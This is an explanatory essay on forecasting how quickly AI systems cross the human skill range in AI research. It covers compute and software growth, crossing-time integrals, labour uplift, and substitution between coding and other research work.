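# Why a constant compute growth rate understates how fast AI crosses the human range in AI research

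## The crossing time that a constant growth rate gives

Companies train modern artificial intelligence (AI) systems by having a computer adjust billions of numbers inside a program until the program predicts text, writes code or solves problems well. More computing power has generally produced more skilled systems. Forecasters use this pattern to estimate how long AI will take to get from the level of a weak but useful human worker in a given field to the level of the best. They estimate how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, the stronger system needs, and divide by the yearly growth of that adjusted quantity. In most fields the result is crude but not biased in either direction. AI research is different because a system with some skill at it can help raise the growth rate used in the calculation.

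### Training compute, software and their product

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. A November 2026 update to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the growth in training compute for leading language models at five times a year since 2020. Growth this fast is easier to count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, because successive increases can then be added instead of multiplied. One OOM means ten times as much, three OOMs mean a thousand times as much, and a fivefold rise is about 0.7 OOM, because 10 to the power 0.7 is close to 5.

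*Software progress* is growth in what a given amount of compute achieves, through better algorithms, data and training methods. OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in 2019. By 2026, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), better algorithms had made it 700 times faster to train a model that predicts text as accurately as GPT-2. That is 2.8 OOMs in seven years, or about 0.4 OOM a year.

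*Effective compute* puts both kinds of growth on one scale:

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

A company that makes its methods ten times as efficient without buying new chips gains 1 OOM of effective compute, the same as if it had kept its old methods and used ten times the computing power. The yearly growth of effective compute, in OOMs, is therefore the growth of training compute plus software progress.

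The single scale is a simplification because it treats a better algorithm as worth the same factor at every size of training run, and for some algorithms the factor changes with size. An Epoch AI newsletter post on software progress describes experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10<sup>15</sup> operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Where gains grow with scale, some measured software progress is a by-product of larger training runs and would fade if the runs stopped growing.

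### Where the human range begins and ends

The *human range* in AI research runs from weak but useful human researchers to the best ones, though neither end is sharply defined. Its *width* is the gap in effective compute between a system at the bottom and a system at the top.

The bottom of the human range is hard to locate because AI systems do not have the same mix of skills as any human beginner. A system may write a week's worth of code in minutes and still choose its experiments badly, so it has entered the range on some tasks but not on others. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, faced the same problem for the economy as a whole, and chose as the starting point the time when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value. Davidson calls the choice fairly arbitrary. A few one-off successes such as automated driving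 could be enough to reach a 5% threshold, while AI might already be transforming the economy by the time it reached 50%.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds it implausible that the best researchers differ from others only in speed, which would let a company match them by running more copies of a mediocre system. Tadepalli's example is that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the research output per unit of compute on those tasks. On this view, more copies cannot bring a system to the top of the human range, though they can still add a good deal of research labour while the system is well short of it.

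### Three OOMs at one OOM a year

Suppose that the width is 3 OOMs, and that computing power and software each add 0.5 OOM a year, roughly a threefold rise in each. Effective compute then grows by 1 OOM a year, and

crossing time = width ÷ growth rate = 3 OOMs ÷ 1 OOM a year = 3 years.

The example's figures are illustrative, though not far from published ones. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply yearly factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for higher spending on it and 3 for better algorithms. They get 11.25 and round it down to tenfold growth, or 1 OOM a year, which they call conservative. About 0.57 OOM of the unrounded total comes from computing power and 0.48 from software, so the split is almost even, as in the example.

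Other estimates are higher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives fivefold yearly growth in training compute and a two- to sixfold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. The best guess in the Epoch AI post is that software progress is tenfold a year when all stages of training are included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. If training compute grows by 0.7 OOM a year, these software figures give the following times to cross the same 3 OOMs.

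| Software progress a year | In OOMs | Total growth, OOMs a year | Time to cross 3 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.3 | 1.0 | 3.0 years |
| 6 times | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.0 years |
| 10 times | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.8 years |
| 50 times | 1.7 | 2.4 | 1.3 years |

The software estimates vary so widely largely because outsiders have little data. Companies often do not disclose how much compute they used, and the standard tests become too easy for new models before anyone can use them to track a long trend.

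The crossing time also depends on the period used to measure the growth rate. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. A measure of the models' error in predicting a fixed sample of the company's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. A forecast based on the average over the earlier years misses that change. But if AI already helped to produce the faster rate, a forecaster who uses that rate and then corrects for feedback would count the same help twice.

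### Evidence on the width

The width of the range is harder to estimate than the growth rate. Davidson's best guess for the gap between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them is 4 OOMs, a factor of 10,000, though about 1 to 8 OOMs is plausible. Davidson estimates that with human investment alone, effective compute in the largest training run would grow by about 0.7 OOM a year at first, and by 0.4 once that run could no longer take a rising share of the world's AI chips. At Davidson's average of 0.5, crossing the 4 OOMs would take 8 years. Davidson describes this as roughly the pace if AI developers used their systems only for demonstrations and nobody deployed them. The simulations in which the systems are deployed give shorter times. The 4 OOMs are only a loose guide to AI research, because the gap covers every kind of cognitive work rather than the spread of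 skill within one profession.

Exams that people also take give another rough estimate. GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 on the human scale, where one standard deviation above the average means better than 84% of people. GPT-4 had perhaps 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute, so each OOM added roughly 0.7 to 1 standard deviation. A more generous guess, for systems close to fully automating AI research, is that a tenfold software gain adds 1.2 standard deviations of skill and also gives three times as many copies, each running 1.25 times as fast.

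In a field of two million, the best few researchers are about 4.5 standard deviations above the average, and the median employee of a leading AI company is perhaps 1.5 above it. Crossing the 3 standard deviations between them takes 2.5 OOMs at the generous rate and 3 to 4.5 at the rate from the exams. Starting from a weaker researcher would widen the gap. Exam marks are a weak measure of research judgement, and the figure for the median employee is a guess, so this calculation supports 3 OOMs only as a reasonable working figure.

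At 1 OOM a year, Davidson's 1 to 8 OOMs would take 1 to 8 years to cross, a wider spread than the growth rates in the table produce. The case for feedback does not depend on knowing how wide the range is, because it compares the time to cross the same range with and without AI help.

### Why chess is different

A chess program that improves from club player to grandmaster does not help its programmers write a better one. Programs that learn from their own games are a partial exception, since better play makes better training data, but even they do not design the next program. People develop the faster chips and better search methods, and the program's skill at chess does not speed up their work. The assumption of a constant growth rate may still be wrong for chess, but not because the program became better at chess.

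In AI research the skill that the forecaster is tracking is also the skill that produces software progress. The argument has four premises:

1. An AI system inside the human range adds to the research labour available for building AI.
2. More research labour speeds up software progress.
3. Software progress is part of the growth of effective compute.
4. Some of the resulting gain arrives before the crossing ends.

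If all four hold, AI crosses the human range in less time than the width of the range divided by the growth rate that human researchers alone would have sustained.

Each premise can be weak without being false. The first fails if checking a system's work takes people as long as doing it themselves. The second depends on experiments. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so ten times the ideas with the same number of chips will not give ten times the progress. The third is true by definition, but it limits the effect. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that software is only one of the two factors in effective compute, so software progress has to speed up by more than the total does. In the example, doubling software progress from 0.5 to 1 OOM a year raises the total only from 1 to 1.5. The fourth is weakened by delay, because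 a system helps to build its successor, which takes time to design and train. In a very quick crossing, most of that help would come too late.

Even weak premises leave some effect. Suppose that AI help makes software progress half as fast again, 0.75 OOM a year, and does so only over the last of the 3 OOMs. That last OOM takes 0.8 of a year and the whole crossing 2.8 years. (When the help grows steadily along the way, an integral over the width replaces the simple division.)

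### A shorter crossing or an explosion

The modest conclusion, that the crossing is shorter than it would have been without AI help, requires only some net help that arrives in time. It does not imply that the crossing will take less than three years. If computing power grew more slowly than the forecaster assumed, as it does in the later part of Davidson's calculation, the crossing could take longer than three years with AI help and longer still without it.

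The strong conclusion is that growth becomes super-exponential, meaning that its percentage rate rises without limit. Growth of 1 OOM a year is ordinary exponential growth, with the same percentage rate every year. Genewein and colleagues describe the extreme case, hyperbolic growth, in which the rate rises with the growing quantity and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. They add that in finite natural systems, frictions typically bend such a curve into an S long before that date. The strong conclusion requires each round of improvement to be more than enough to produce the next, even as ideas become harder to find, and the four premises do not establish that it will be.

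One can be confident that full automation of AI research will come sooner but unsure whether an intelligence explosion will follow. Davidson (2026) took this position in *Updates from METR report*, after the AI evaluation group METR reported on research inside the AI company Anthropic. Davidson counted the findings as a strong reason to expect full automation sooner, but only a moderate reason to expect progress to keep accelerating afterwards until it reached superintelligence.

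In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarks that many people have since questioned this. Cunningham and colleagues explain that an explosion need not follow, because diminishing returns or a bottleneck somewhere in the loop can stop the acceleration.

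Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* put the turning point elsewhere, at the "crossover". The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* quotes Bostrom's definition of this as the point after which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own actions rather than the work of others. The four premises apply before the crossover, and before Good's machine, which lies beyond the top of the human range. They already apply to some degree when AI supplies a tenth of the research labour and people do the rest.

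## How crossing time changes when growth speeds up on the way

Dividing the width of the range by a growth rate gives the right crossing time only if the rate is constant. If it changes, a forecaster can cut the range into stretches, divide the width of each by its own growth rate, and add up the times. Suppose effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year over the first OOM of the range, 1.5 over the second and 2 over the third. The three stretches take 1, 0.67 and 0.5 years, so the crossing takes about 2.2 years, compared with 3 years at a constant 1 OOM a year.

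### The crossing time as an integral

When growth changes smoothly, the stretches have to be very short, and the sum becomes an integral. Let W be the width and x the distance already covered, both in OOMs, and let g(x) be the growth rate at that point, in OOMs a year. A tiny stretch dx takes dx/g(x) years, so the crossing time T is

T = ∫ dx / g(x), from x = 0 to x = W.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, derives the same formula for any measure of AI capability, A, that grows at a rate f(A). The time to reach a given level is the integral of 1/f(A) up to that level. Counting in OOMs changes the variable of integration but gives the same time. If growth stays at its starting rate, g<sub>0</sub>, the integral reduces to the old division, W/g<sub>0</sub>.

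AI crosses the range sooner than the starting rate implies if g(x) never falls below g<sub>0</sub> and exceeds it over some part of the range. Every stretch then takes at most as long as it would at the starting rate, and the stretches in that part take less time, so the total is less than W/g<sub>0</sub>.

The proof does not require growth to keep accelerating. Growth could rise by a tenth in the middle of the range and then fall back to g<sub>0</sub>, and the crossing would still be shorter. The integral stops at W, so growth beyond the best human researchers does not affect it. Ord describes a path on which AI help raises growth from the rate of human-only research to a much higher automated rate, where it levels off because cycles of the feedback loop cannot get any shorter. AI on such a path can cross the human range very quickly even though its growth rate stays finite.

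### Comparing growth profiles

Take the running example of 3 OOMs at a starting rate of 1 OOM a year, and suppose that growth rises in a straight line with distance until, at the top of the range, it is m times its starting rate. The integral is then

T = (W / g<sub>0</sub>) × ln m / (m − 1),

where ln is the natural logarithm. If growth doubles by the top, the crossing takes 3 × 0.69 = 2.1 years. If it reaches 5.5 times its starting rate, the crossing takes 1.1 years.

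If computing power keeps adding 0.5 OOM a year, half of the starting growth, these are demanding assumptions about software. Total growth of 2 OOMs a year needs software progress to triple, and 5.5 OOMs a year needs it to become ten times as fast. (Whether AI help can do this depends on how much research labour the systems supply and how far extra labour speeds up progress.)

The table splits each crossing by OOM and adds two cases. In one, growth stays at 1 OOM a year for the first half of the range, then rises linearly to 5.5 OOMs a year. The other comes from a toy model by Davidson, in which growth is inversely proportional to the remaining distance.

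| Growth, OOMs a year | Years for first OOM | Second OOM | Third OOM | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Rises steadily from 1 to 2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Rises steadily from 1 to 5.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 1 until halfway, then rises to 5.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| Inverse to the distance left | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

In Davidson's case, growth becomes infinite at the very end of the range, yet the speed-up only halves the crossing time. By the time growth is extremely fast, hardly any of the range is left to cross. The first half of the range takes three-quarters of the total time.

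The same thing happens to a lesser degree in the third row. More than half of the 1.1 years is spent on the first OOM, where growth is still between 1 and 2.5 OOMs a year. Doubling growth throughout that OOM would save another 0.3 years, compared with only 0.1 years for doubling it throughout the last OOM.

For this reason, a forecaster cannot find the crossing time by averaging the growth rates along the range. In the third row, the average over the distance is 3.25 OOMs a year, which would give a crossing time of 0.9 years, which is too short. Similarly, a driver who covers 60 kilometres at 30 kilometres an hour and another 60 at 60 takes three hours. The average speed is 40 kilometres an hour, not 45, because the driver spends more time at the lower speed. Davidson's rule that the time is roughly distance divided by average speed is correct if the average is taken over time, but a forecaster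 must work out the integral to know that average.

### The shape of the rise between fixed endpoints

Two forecasters who agree on the growth rate at both ends of the range can still disagree about the crossing time if they disagree about how the rate rises in between. A mistake in the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025, shows how much this matters. The forecasters assumed that AI made research progress about 1.1 times as fast as it would be without AI, and that this multiplier would reach 8.5 with the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. They then had to choose how the multiplier would rise between those values.

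The code for the AI 2027 timelines model used a multiplier for how much AI speeds up research, which rose from 1.1 to 8.5. It raised the multiplier by the same percentage for each equal step of progress, which put it at 3.06 halfway. A physicist who blogs as titotal extended the curve backwards and found multipliers below 1 for earlier years. That makes no sense if the comparison is with using no AI, unless AI was slowing the researchers down. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* explains that the forecasters had meant to apply the steady percentage rise only to the part of the multiplier above 1, which goes from 0.1 to 7.5. That part is 0.87 halfway, so the multiplier is 1.87. This one correction pushed back their median date for the superhuman coder by nine months.

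The integral shows why the change was so large. If human researchers alone would cross 3 OOMs in 3 years, and the multiplier applies to all of growth, the crossing takes 1.2 years with the code's version of the multiplier and 1.6 years with the intended version. With a multiplier that rises in a straight line between the same endpoints, reaching 4.8 halfway, it takes only 0.8 years. The crossing time therefore varies by a factor of two, although the multiplier starts at 1.1 and ends at 8.5 in all three versions.

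The forecasters chose the intended version because their intuition was that raising a speed-up from 10% to 20% is about as hard as raising it from 100% to 200%. Under that assumption, the multiplier stays close to 1 for a long time, and most of the benefit comes late.

Recent models often use the steady percentage rise. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies it between an AI that automates coding and one that surpasses human scientists in every field, by which point research is ten times as fast for the same amount of computing power. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses the same curve. A power law in effective compute also produces this curve when effective compute is measured in OOMs. For example, in the fully automated case in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), growth is more than ten times as fast after nine doublings of software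 quality, or 2.7 OOMs.

In the running example, a tenfold rise of this kind gives a crossing time of 1.2 years if nothing else changes, while a straight-line rise to the same level gives 0.8 years. One can therefore infer little about crossing time from the tenfold figure without knowing how early the rise begins.

### Why late feedback saves little

The fourth row of the table is the clearest case of a late rise. Growth reaches 5.5 OOMs a year, as in the third row, but the crossing takes 2.1 years, about as long as when growth only doubles from a steady start. The first 1.5 OOMs take 1.5 years, and later acceleration can't shorten that time.

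More generally, suppose that growth stays at g<sub>0</sub> for the first a OOMs and feedback begins only then. The crossing time is

T = a / g<sub>0</sub> + ∫ dx / g(x), from x = a to x = W.

The integral cannot be negative, so T is at least a/g<sub>0</sub>, and feedback can save at most (W − a)/g<sub>0</sub>. Even if growth were infinitely fast in the second half of the range, the crossing would still take 1.5 years. If AI starts helping only in the last OOM, the crossing takes at least two years.

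A small early speedup can therefore shorten the crossing more than a huge late one. Growth that is 25% faster across the whole range cuts the crossing from 3 years to 2.4, while infinitely fast growth over just the last half-OOM would cut it only to 2.5.

The bound also makes the result depend on where the range begins, which is hard to settle for AI research. If a forecaster moves the bottom down by 1 OOM, to systems too weak to help, the crossing takes a year longer with or without feedback. Feedback still saves the same number of years, but they are a smaller share of the total. So two people can agree on every growth rate but disagree about whether feedback has a large effect, because one of them includes more unaided progress in the range.

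### Which growth rate to start from

A *growth multiplier* is how many times faster effective compute grows with AI help than with human researchers alone. It should be applied to the human-only growth rate, because applying it to recent measured growth would double-count any help AI has already given.

Suppose growth measured at the bottom of the range is 1 OOM a year, and that this already includes a 1.25x speedup from AI help. The human-only rate is then 0.8 OOMs a year. If the multiplier rises linearly to 2.5 at the top of the range, growth rises from 1 to 2 OOMs a year and the crossing takes 2.1 years. A forecaster who applies the same multipliers to the measured rate counts the existing AI help twice, and so gets growth of 1.25 to 2.5 OOMs a year and a crossing time of 1.7 years. Dividing every multiplier by its value at the time of the measurement corrects this error.

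Comparing the crossing with the human-only rate gives the total time AI help saves, while comparing it with the measured rate gives the error in a constant-rate forecast. In this example, human researchers alone would need 3.75 years, so AI help saves 1.7 years. A constant-rate forecast from the measured rate is 3 years, which is 0.9 years too long. The same distinction applies to Davidson's toy model. Over the last 80% of the distance, the crossing is 2.5 times as fast as with no AI help, which matches the effect of automation in Davidson's full simulations. But growth is already 1.25 times the human-only rate when that stretch begins, so the crossing is only twice as fast as it would be if growth stayed at that starting rate.

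In Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), the starting multiplier accounts for most of the reduction in crossing time. They estimate that people would need about 4 years without AI help to get from a superhuman coder to an AI that can do the whole job of the best human researcher, unless the first such coder can already do it. They assume training compute doesn't grow, so all the growth comes from software progress. With AI help, the multiplier rises from 5 to 25 along the way, at a constant percentage rate.

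Putting these figures into the integral gives 0.4 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulated median is lower, at 0.3 years, at least partly because it includes a 15% chance that there is no gap to cross. A constant multiplier of 5 would cut the 4 years to 0.8, so the help available at the start accounts for 3.2 of the 3.6 years saved, and the acceleration on the way for only 0.4. The starting figure of 5, which they call just a guess, therefore matters more to the result than the rise to 25.

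In their definition, the human-only baseline is an imagined company that keeps hiring at its historical rate, so the comparison is not with today's staff. The company may use AI for fixed tasks such as generating training data, but not for choosing or carrying out experiments. A forecaster who held the number of researchers constant would get a lower baseline, and therefore a higher multiplier, from the same events.

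Nobody can observe the human-only rate directly once researchers use AI every day. METR (2026) cites self-reported productivity gains of around 2x in its own work and around 4x in Anthropic's report on its model Mythos Preview, and notes that both sources urge great caution. If progress had sped up as much as productivity, measured growth of 1 OOM a year would imply a human-only rate of 0.25 to 0.5 OOMs a year. Progress has probably sped up less, since experiments also need computing power, but the range illustrates the uncertainty.

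Measuring the acceleration of AI capabilities avoids self-reports but doesn't show what caused the acceleration. METR points out that one must also estimate how much human research and training compute contributed, and that the acceleration shows up only after a new model exists. *Agreements Have a Clock* illustrates how large the other contributions can be. In its model, the speed of progress depends on how much computing power is used for research and how capable AI has become. That computing power doubles every six months, which by itself doubles the speed of progress every year.

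If a crossing would take 3 years at the starting speed, this growth in computing power shortens it to 1.6 years even if AI's help with research doesn't improve. Adding the tenfold rise in research productivity shortens it to 0.9 years. Feedback therefore accounts for about 0.7 of the 2.1 years saved, and a forecaster who credited it with the whole saving would overstate its effect about threefold.

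### When other inputs slow down

If the contribution of money, chips and researchers falls by more than AI adds, g(x) drops below g<sub>0</sub> and the proof no longer applies. Faster growth elsewhere can make up for a short dip, but a long one can outweigh the feedback.

Suppose that in the running example computing power adds 0.5 OOM a year during the first OOM of the crossing and only 0.1 after that, while AI help raises software progress from 0.5 to 0.75 OOM a year at the same point. Total growth falls from 1 to 0.85 OOM a year, and the crossing takes 3.4 years, longer than the constant-rate forecast of 3 years. Without AI help, growth would have fallen to 0.6 and the crossing would have taken 4.3 years, so AI help still saved almost a year.

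Training data can cause a similar error less visibly. Cunningham and colleagues treat data as an input to capability separate from effective compute. If the supply of useful data doesn't keep up, effective compute may grow on schedule while each OOM adds less skill. The human range then spans more OOMs, and a forecaster who looked only at the growth rate would miss the delay.

In Davidson's best-guess scenario, the slowdown in human investment and the feedback from AI automation roughly cancel. At its initial pace of about 0.7 OOM a year, human investment alone would cross the 4 OOMs in 5.7 years. Davidson's full model, which includes the later investment slowdown and further bottlenecks, gives about 12 years without AI automation and about 5 with it. Extending the initial rate therefore gives a crossing time within a year of the full model's, even though it ignores automation, which shortens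 the crossing by about seven years.

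## How much AI systems add to research as their skill rises

The growth multipliers in these calculations are assumptions. They depend on the link between more capable AI and faster algorithmic progress. In a 2026 note for METR, two researchers who co-wrote the paper by Cunningham and colleagues call this link the most uncertain relationship in their model. The first half of the link is the research labour that AI systems supply.

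*Labour uplift* is how many times faster human researchers would have to work without AI to match what they now achieve with it. If the uplift is 2, a company's staff produce as much research with AI as they would without it if they did everything, including meetings, twice as fast. Ryan Greenblatt calls this serial labour acceleration in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), and distinguishes it from other things people call productivity. Doubling the number of staff increases output much less than doubling everyone's speed. The time AI saves on this week's tasks is also a poor guide to uplift, because people use AI for low-value tasks that they would otherwise have skipped.

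METR (2026) studied records of seven technical staff using a coding agent in January 2026, and estimated that the agent sped up the tasks they gave it by a factor of about 1.5 to 13. Those figures exclude work the staff did without the agent, so the speedup across all their work was probably much lower.

### Tasks, copies, speed and quality

How much AI adds to research depends on the share of research tasks it can do, the number of copies a company can run, and the speed and quality of each copy's work. Speed and the number of copies are high from the start, because even a system that can barely do useful research writes faster than any person, and a company with enough chips can run many copies of it.

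The quality of AI systems' work can still rise a lot, and the share of tasks they can do rises with it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that in May 2026 its Claude models succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks staff gave them in coding sessions, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier, though another copy of Claude judged success.

The rise is uneven. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. AI is now above the human range on this task, but the task has a fixed goal and an immediate score, which much research lacks.

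Nobody has a good measure of the share of research tasks that AI can do. In Epoch AI's *Toward an O∗NET for AI R&D* (2026), Denain, Kwon and Ho divide the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks, such as watching a training run for faults, and rate each from 0 to 5 for how far AI automates it. At 2, AI speeds up parts of a task that a person still directs. At 4, it does most of the task from a general request, and at 5 it needs little or no human involvement. The share therefore depends on how high a rating a task needs before it counts as one AI can do. The list may also go out of date, since AI systems doing research might not need to write each other summary memos, and automation may create tasks that nobody does today.

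### The size of the AI workforce

The number of copies is easier to estimate. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, work it out from tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model produces one at a time. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 5 × 10<sup>5</sup> tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which stand in for a researcher's working day. Then

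10<sup>13</sup> tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10<sup>5</sup> tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10<sup>7</sup> researchers.

Chan and colleagues use a range of 2 million to 200 million tokens per researcher-day, which allows for their central estimate being ten times too high or too low. Leading AI companies employ thousands of human researchers.

The calculation assumes that an AI system as skilled as an expert researcher would cost about as much to run as today's systems. If it needed 100 times as much computation for a day's work, the range would fall to between 20,000 and 2 million. Epoch AI estimates that the price of AI falls 13-fold a year. If that continued, the hundredfold extra cost would disappear in less than two years.

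The method comes from an October 2025 estimate by Epoch AI, which converted OpenAI's token output into a number of human workers in two ways. The first assumes that people think at around 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in a working day, which makes OpenAI's output equivalent to 80 million workers. The second uses the 800,000 to 8 million tokens that GPT-5 used on software tasks that took a person a day, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. Comparing the computing power of OpenAI's chips with that of a human brain gives about 100,000 workers, which is below the interval.

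Epoch AI counted workers only for tasks that AI could already do. At the bottom of the human range, a company may have millions of workers for some tasks and none for the rest, and adding chips gives it more workers only for the tasks AI can already do. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing power grew 2.6 times. If AI took three years to cross the human range, that rate would multiply the copies of an unchanged system by almost a hundred, although a company that moves to a larger model or serves more customers has fewer copies left for research.

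*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) forecasts that each leading company's effective workforce will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, a lower estimate than these token counts give.

### From copies to labour uplift

A million AI researchers would give a company less than a thousand times the labour of a thousand people, because a large group duplicates work and has to wait for results. Making researchers faster adds more than increasing their number. Some figures for a company that has just automated all of its research illustrate this, though all of them are guesses.

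Suppose that the company uses a sixth of its computing power to run AIs as good as the best human researchers, and that this is enough for about a million of them at human speed. It could instead run 15,000 copies at 60 times human speed. Of that 60, a factor of 3 comes from longer working hours and 5 from faster thinking. Better coordination adds a factor of 2, and so does handing easier steps to quicker models. The company's 3,000 human researchers are worth about 600 of the best ones, so the AI workforce is 25 times as large after adjusting for quality. If ten times as many researchers are worth only 3.5 times the speed (a power of 0.55), then

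labour uplift = 60 × (15,000 ÷ 600)<sup>0.55</sup> ≈ 350.

Speed accounts for a factor of 60. The remaining factor of 5.9 comes equally from having five times as many workers and from each being worth five average employees. If the company ran all million copies at human speed, the uplift would be under 60. Even that may be too high, since Phil Trammell argues in his July 2026 report in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* that how well work can be divided and recombined may limit what millions of virtual researchers can achieve.

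At the other end of the range, Greenblatt guessed in the Redwood Research post that Anthropic's uplift in April 2026 was about 1.55 overall and 1.75 for research engineering. The uplift could therefore rise more than two hundredfold during the crossing. The time saved depends on how early the rise comes.

### Bottlenecks and substitution

A researcher might spend half of each week writing code and the other half choosing experiments, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. If AI does all the coding instantly and nothing else changes, the researcher can spend the whole week on those other tasks. That only doubles the number of projects the researcher finishes, and an even better coding system would not increase it further.

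This is known in computing as Amdahl's law. If AI does a share f of the work s times as fast, and every project needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions,

labour uplift = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/s).

When s is very large, the uplift is 2 if AI does half the work, 10 if it does 90% and 100 if it does 99%. The time people spend checking AI's work counts as part of the human share. If AI does the coding, which was half the work, but people need 30% of the old coding time to review it, the uplift falls from 2 to 1.5. Anthropic describes human code review as a new bottleneck, and now has Claude read every proposed change as well. In a retrospective test, Claude's review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, so it does not yet replace a careful human reviewer.

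Projects do not always need inputs in the same proportions, however. A researcher with free code can build ten versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which to build, given enough computing power to test them. Economists describe this flexibility with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs people use when the inputs' relative cost changes by 1%. At σ = 0 the proportions are fixed and Amdahl's law applies. The table gives the labour uplift when AI speeds up half of the original work and researchers reallocate their time optimally.

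| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | AI 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 5.5 | 51 | No limit |

The uplift varies across the possible values of σ by a factor of three at a tenfold speedup and by a factor of 25 at a hundredfold speedup. Evidence from today's modest speedups therefore doesn't settle how much uplift faster systems will give.

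### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May. The company says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because line counts don't measure quality.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated the labour uplift that the eightfold figure would imply. In the simplest version, σ is 1 and researchers used to spend half their time coding. Research output is then proportional to the square root of code output, so eight times the code gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8.

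This answer barely changes with σ, which is surprising given the table above. The table assumes a given coding speed for AI, whereas Kwa gives the amount of code produced, which also depends on how researchers spend their time. If code is a poor substitute for other work (σ = 0.5), researchers shift away from coding as it gets faster. An eightfold rise in code output then requires AI to make coding 23 times as fast, which frees enough time for an uplift of 2.75. If code is a good substitute (σ = 2), researchers spend 83% of their time on it, so a speedup of 4.8 is enough to produce the same output, and the uplift is 2.9.

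Fixed proportions cannot explain the figure. With half of the original work unchanged, researchers would have no use for more than twice as much code. Kwa takes this as evidence that coding and other research work are not strict complements. But the inference fails if much of the new code is useless.

The share of time that researchers used to spend coding affects the uplift much more than σ does. Kwa uses 50%, roughly the median of the values people suggested, but is very uncertain about it. The same formula gives an uplift of 1.9 at 30% and 4.3 at 70%.

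The other doubts concern the code itself. AI may speed up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, which would lower Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. It may also use more lines for the same job. In METR's randomised experiment of early 2025, software developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If the factor at Anthropic is 1.8, the uplift is about 2. People also use AI to write code they would not have written by hand, such as a web page for watching a long experiment. For this reason, Redwood Research guessed in October 2025 that engineers could have AI write 90% of their code and still be less than twice as productive.

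Kwa's central estimate of the uplift after these corrections is 2.5, from coding tools alone. Speeding up the rest of the job by a factor of 1.3 would raise the simple estimate from 2.8 to 3.2. Nate Rush, a METR colleague whom Kwa quotes, objects that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times than 8. By the square-root rule, that would be an uplift of 1.6.

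An uplift of 1.6 still supports the first premise, that AI inside the human range adds to research labour. It is well below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's researchers reported with Mythos Preview, though the company expects that their figure was somewhat too high.

### Whether the gains come early or late

Even if AI will eventually do every research task 100 times as fast as a person, how early the gains come depends on how easily tasks can substitute for one another. The table shows the labour uplift as the share of tasks AI can do grows, assuming it does each of those tasks at that speed.

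| Share of work AI can do | Fixed proportions (σ = 0) | Easier substitution (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 10 |
| 75% | 3.9 | 32 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 63 |
| 99% | 50 | 95 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 |

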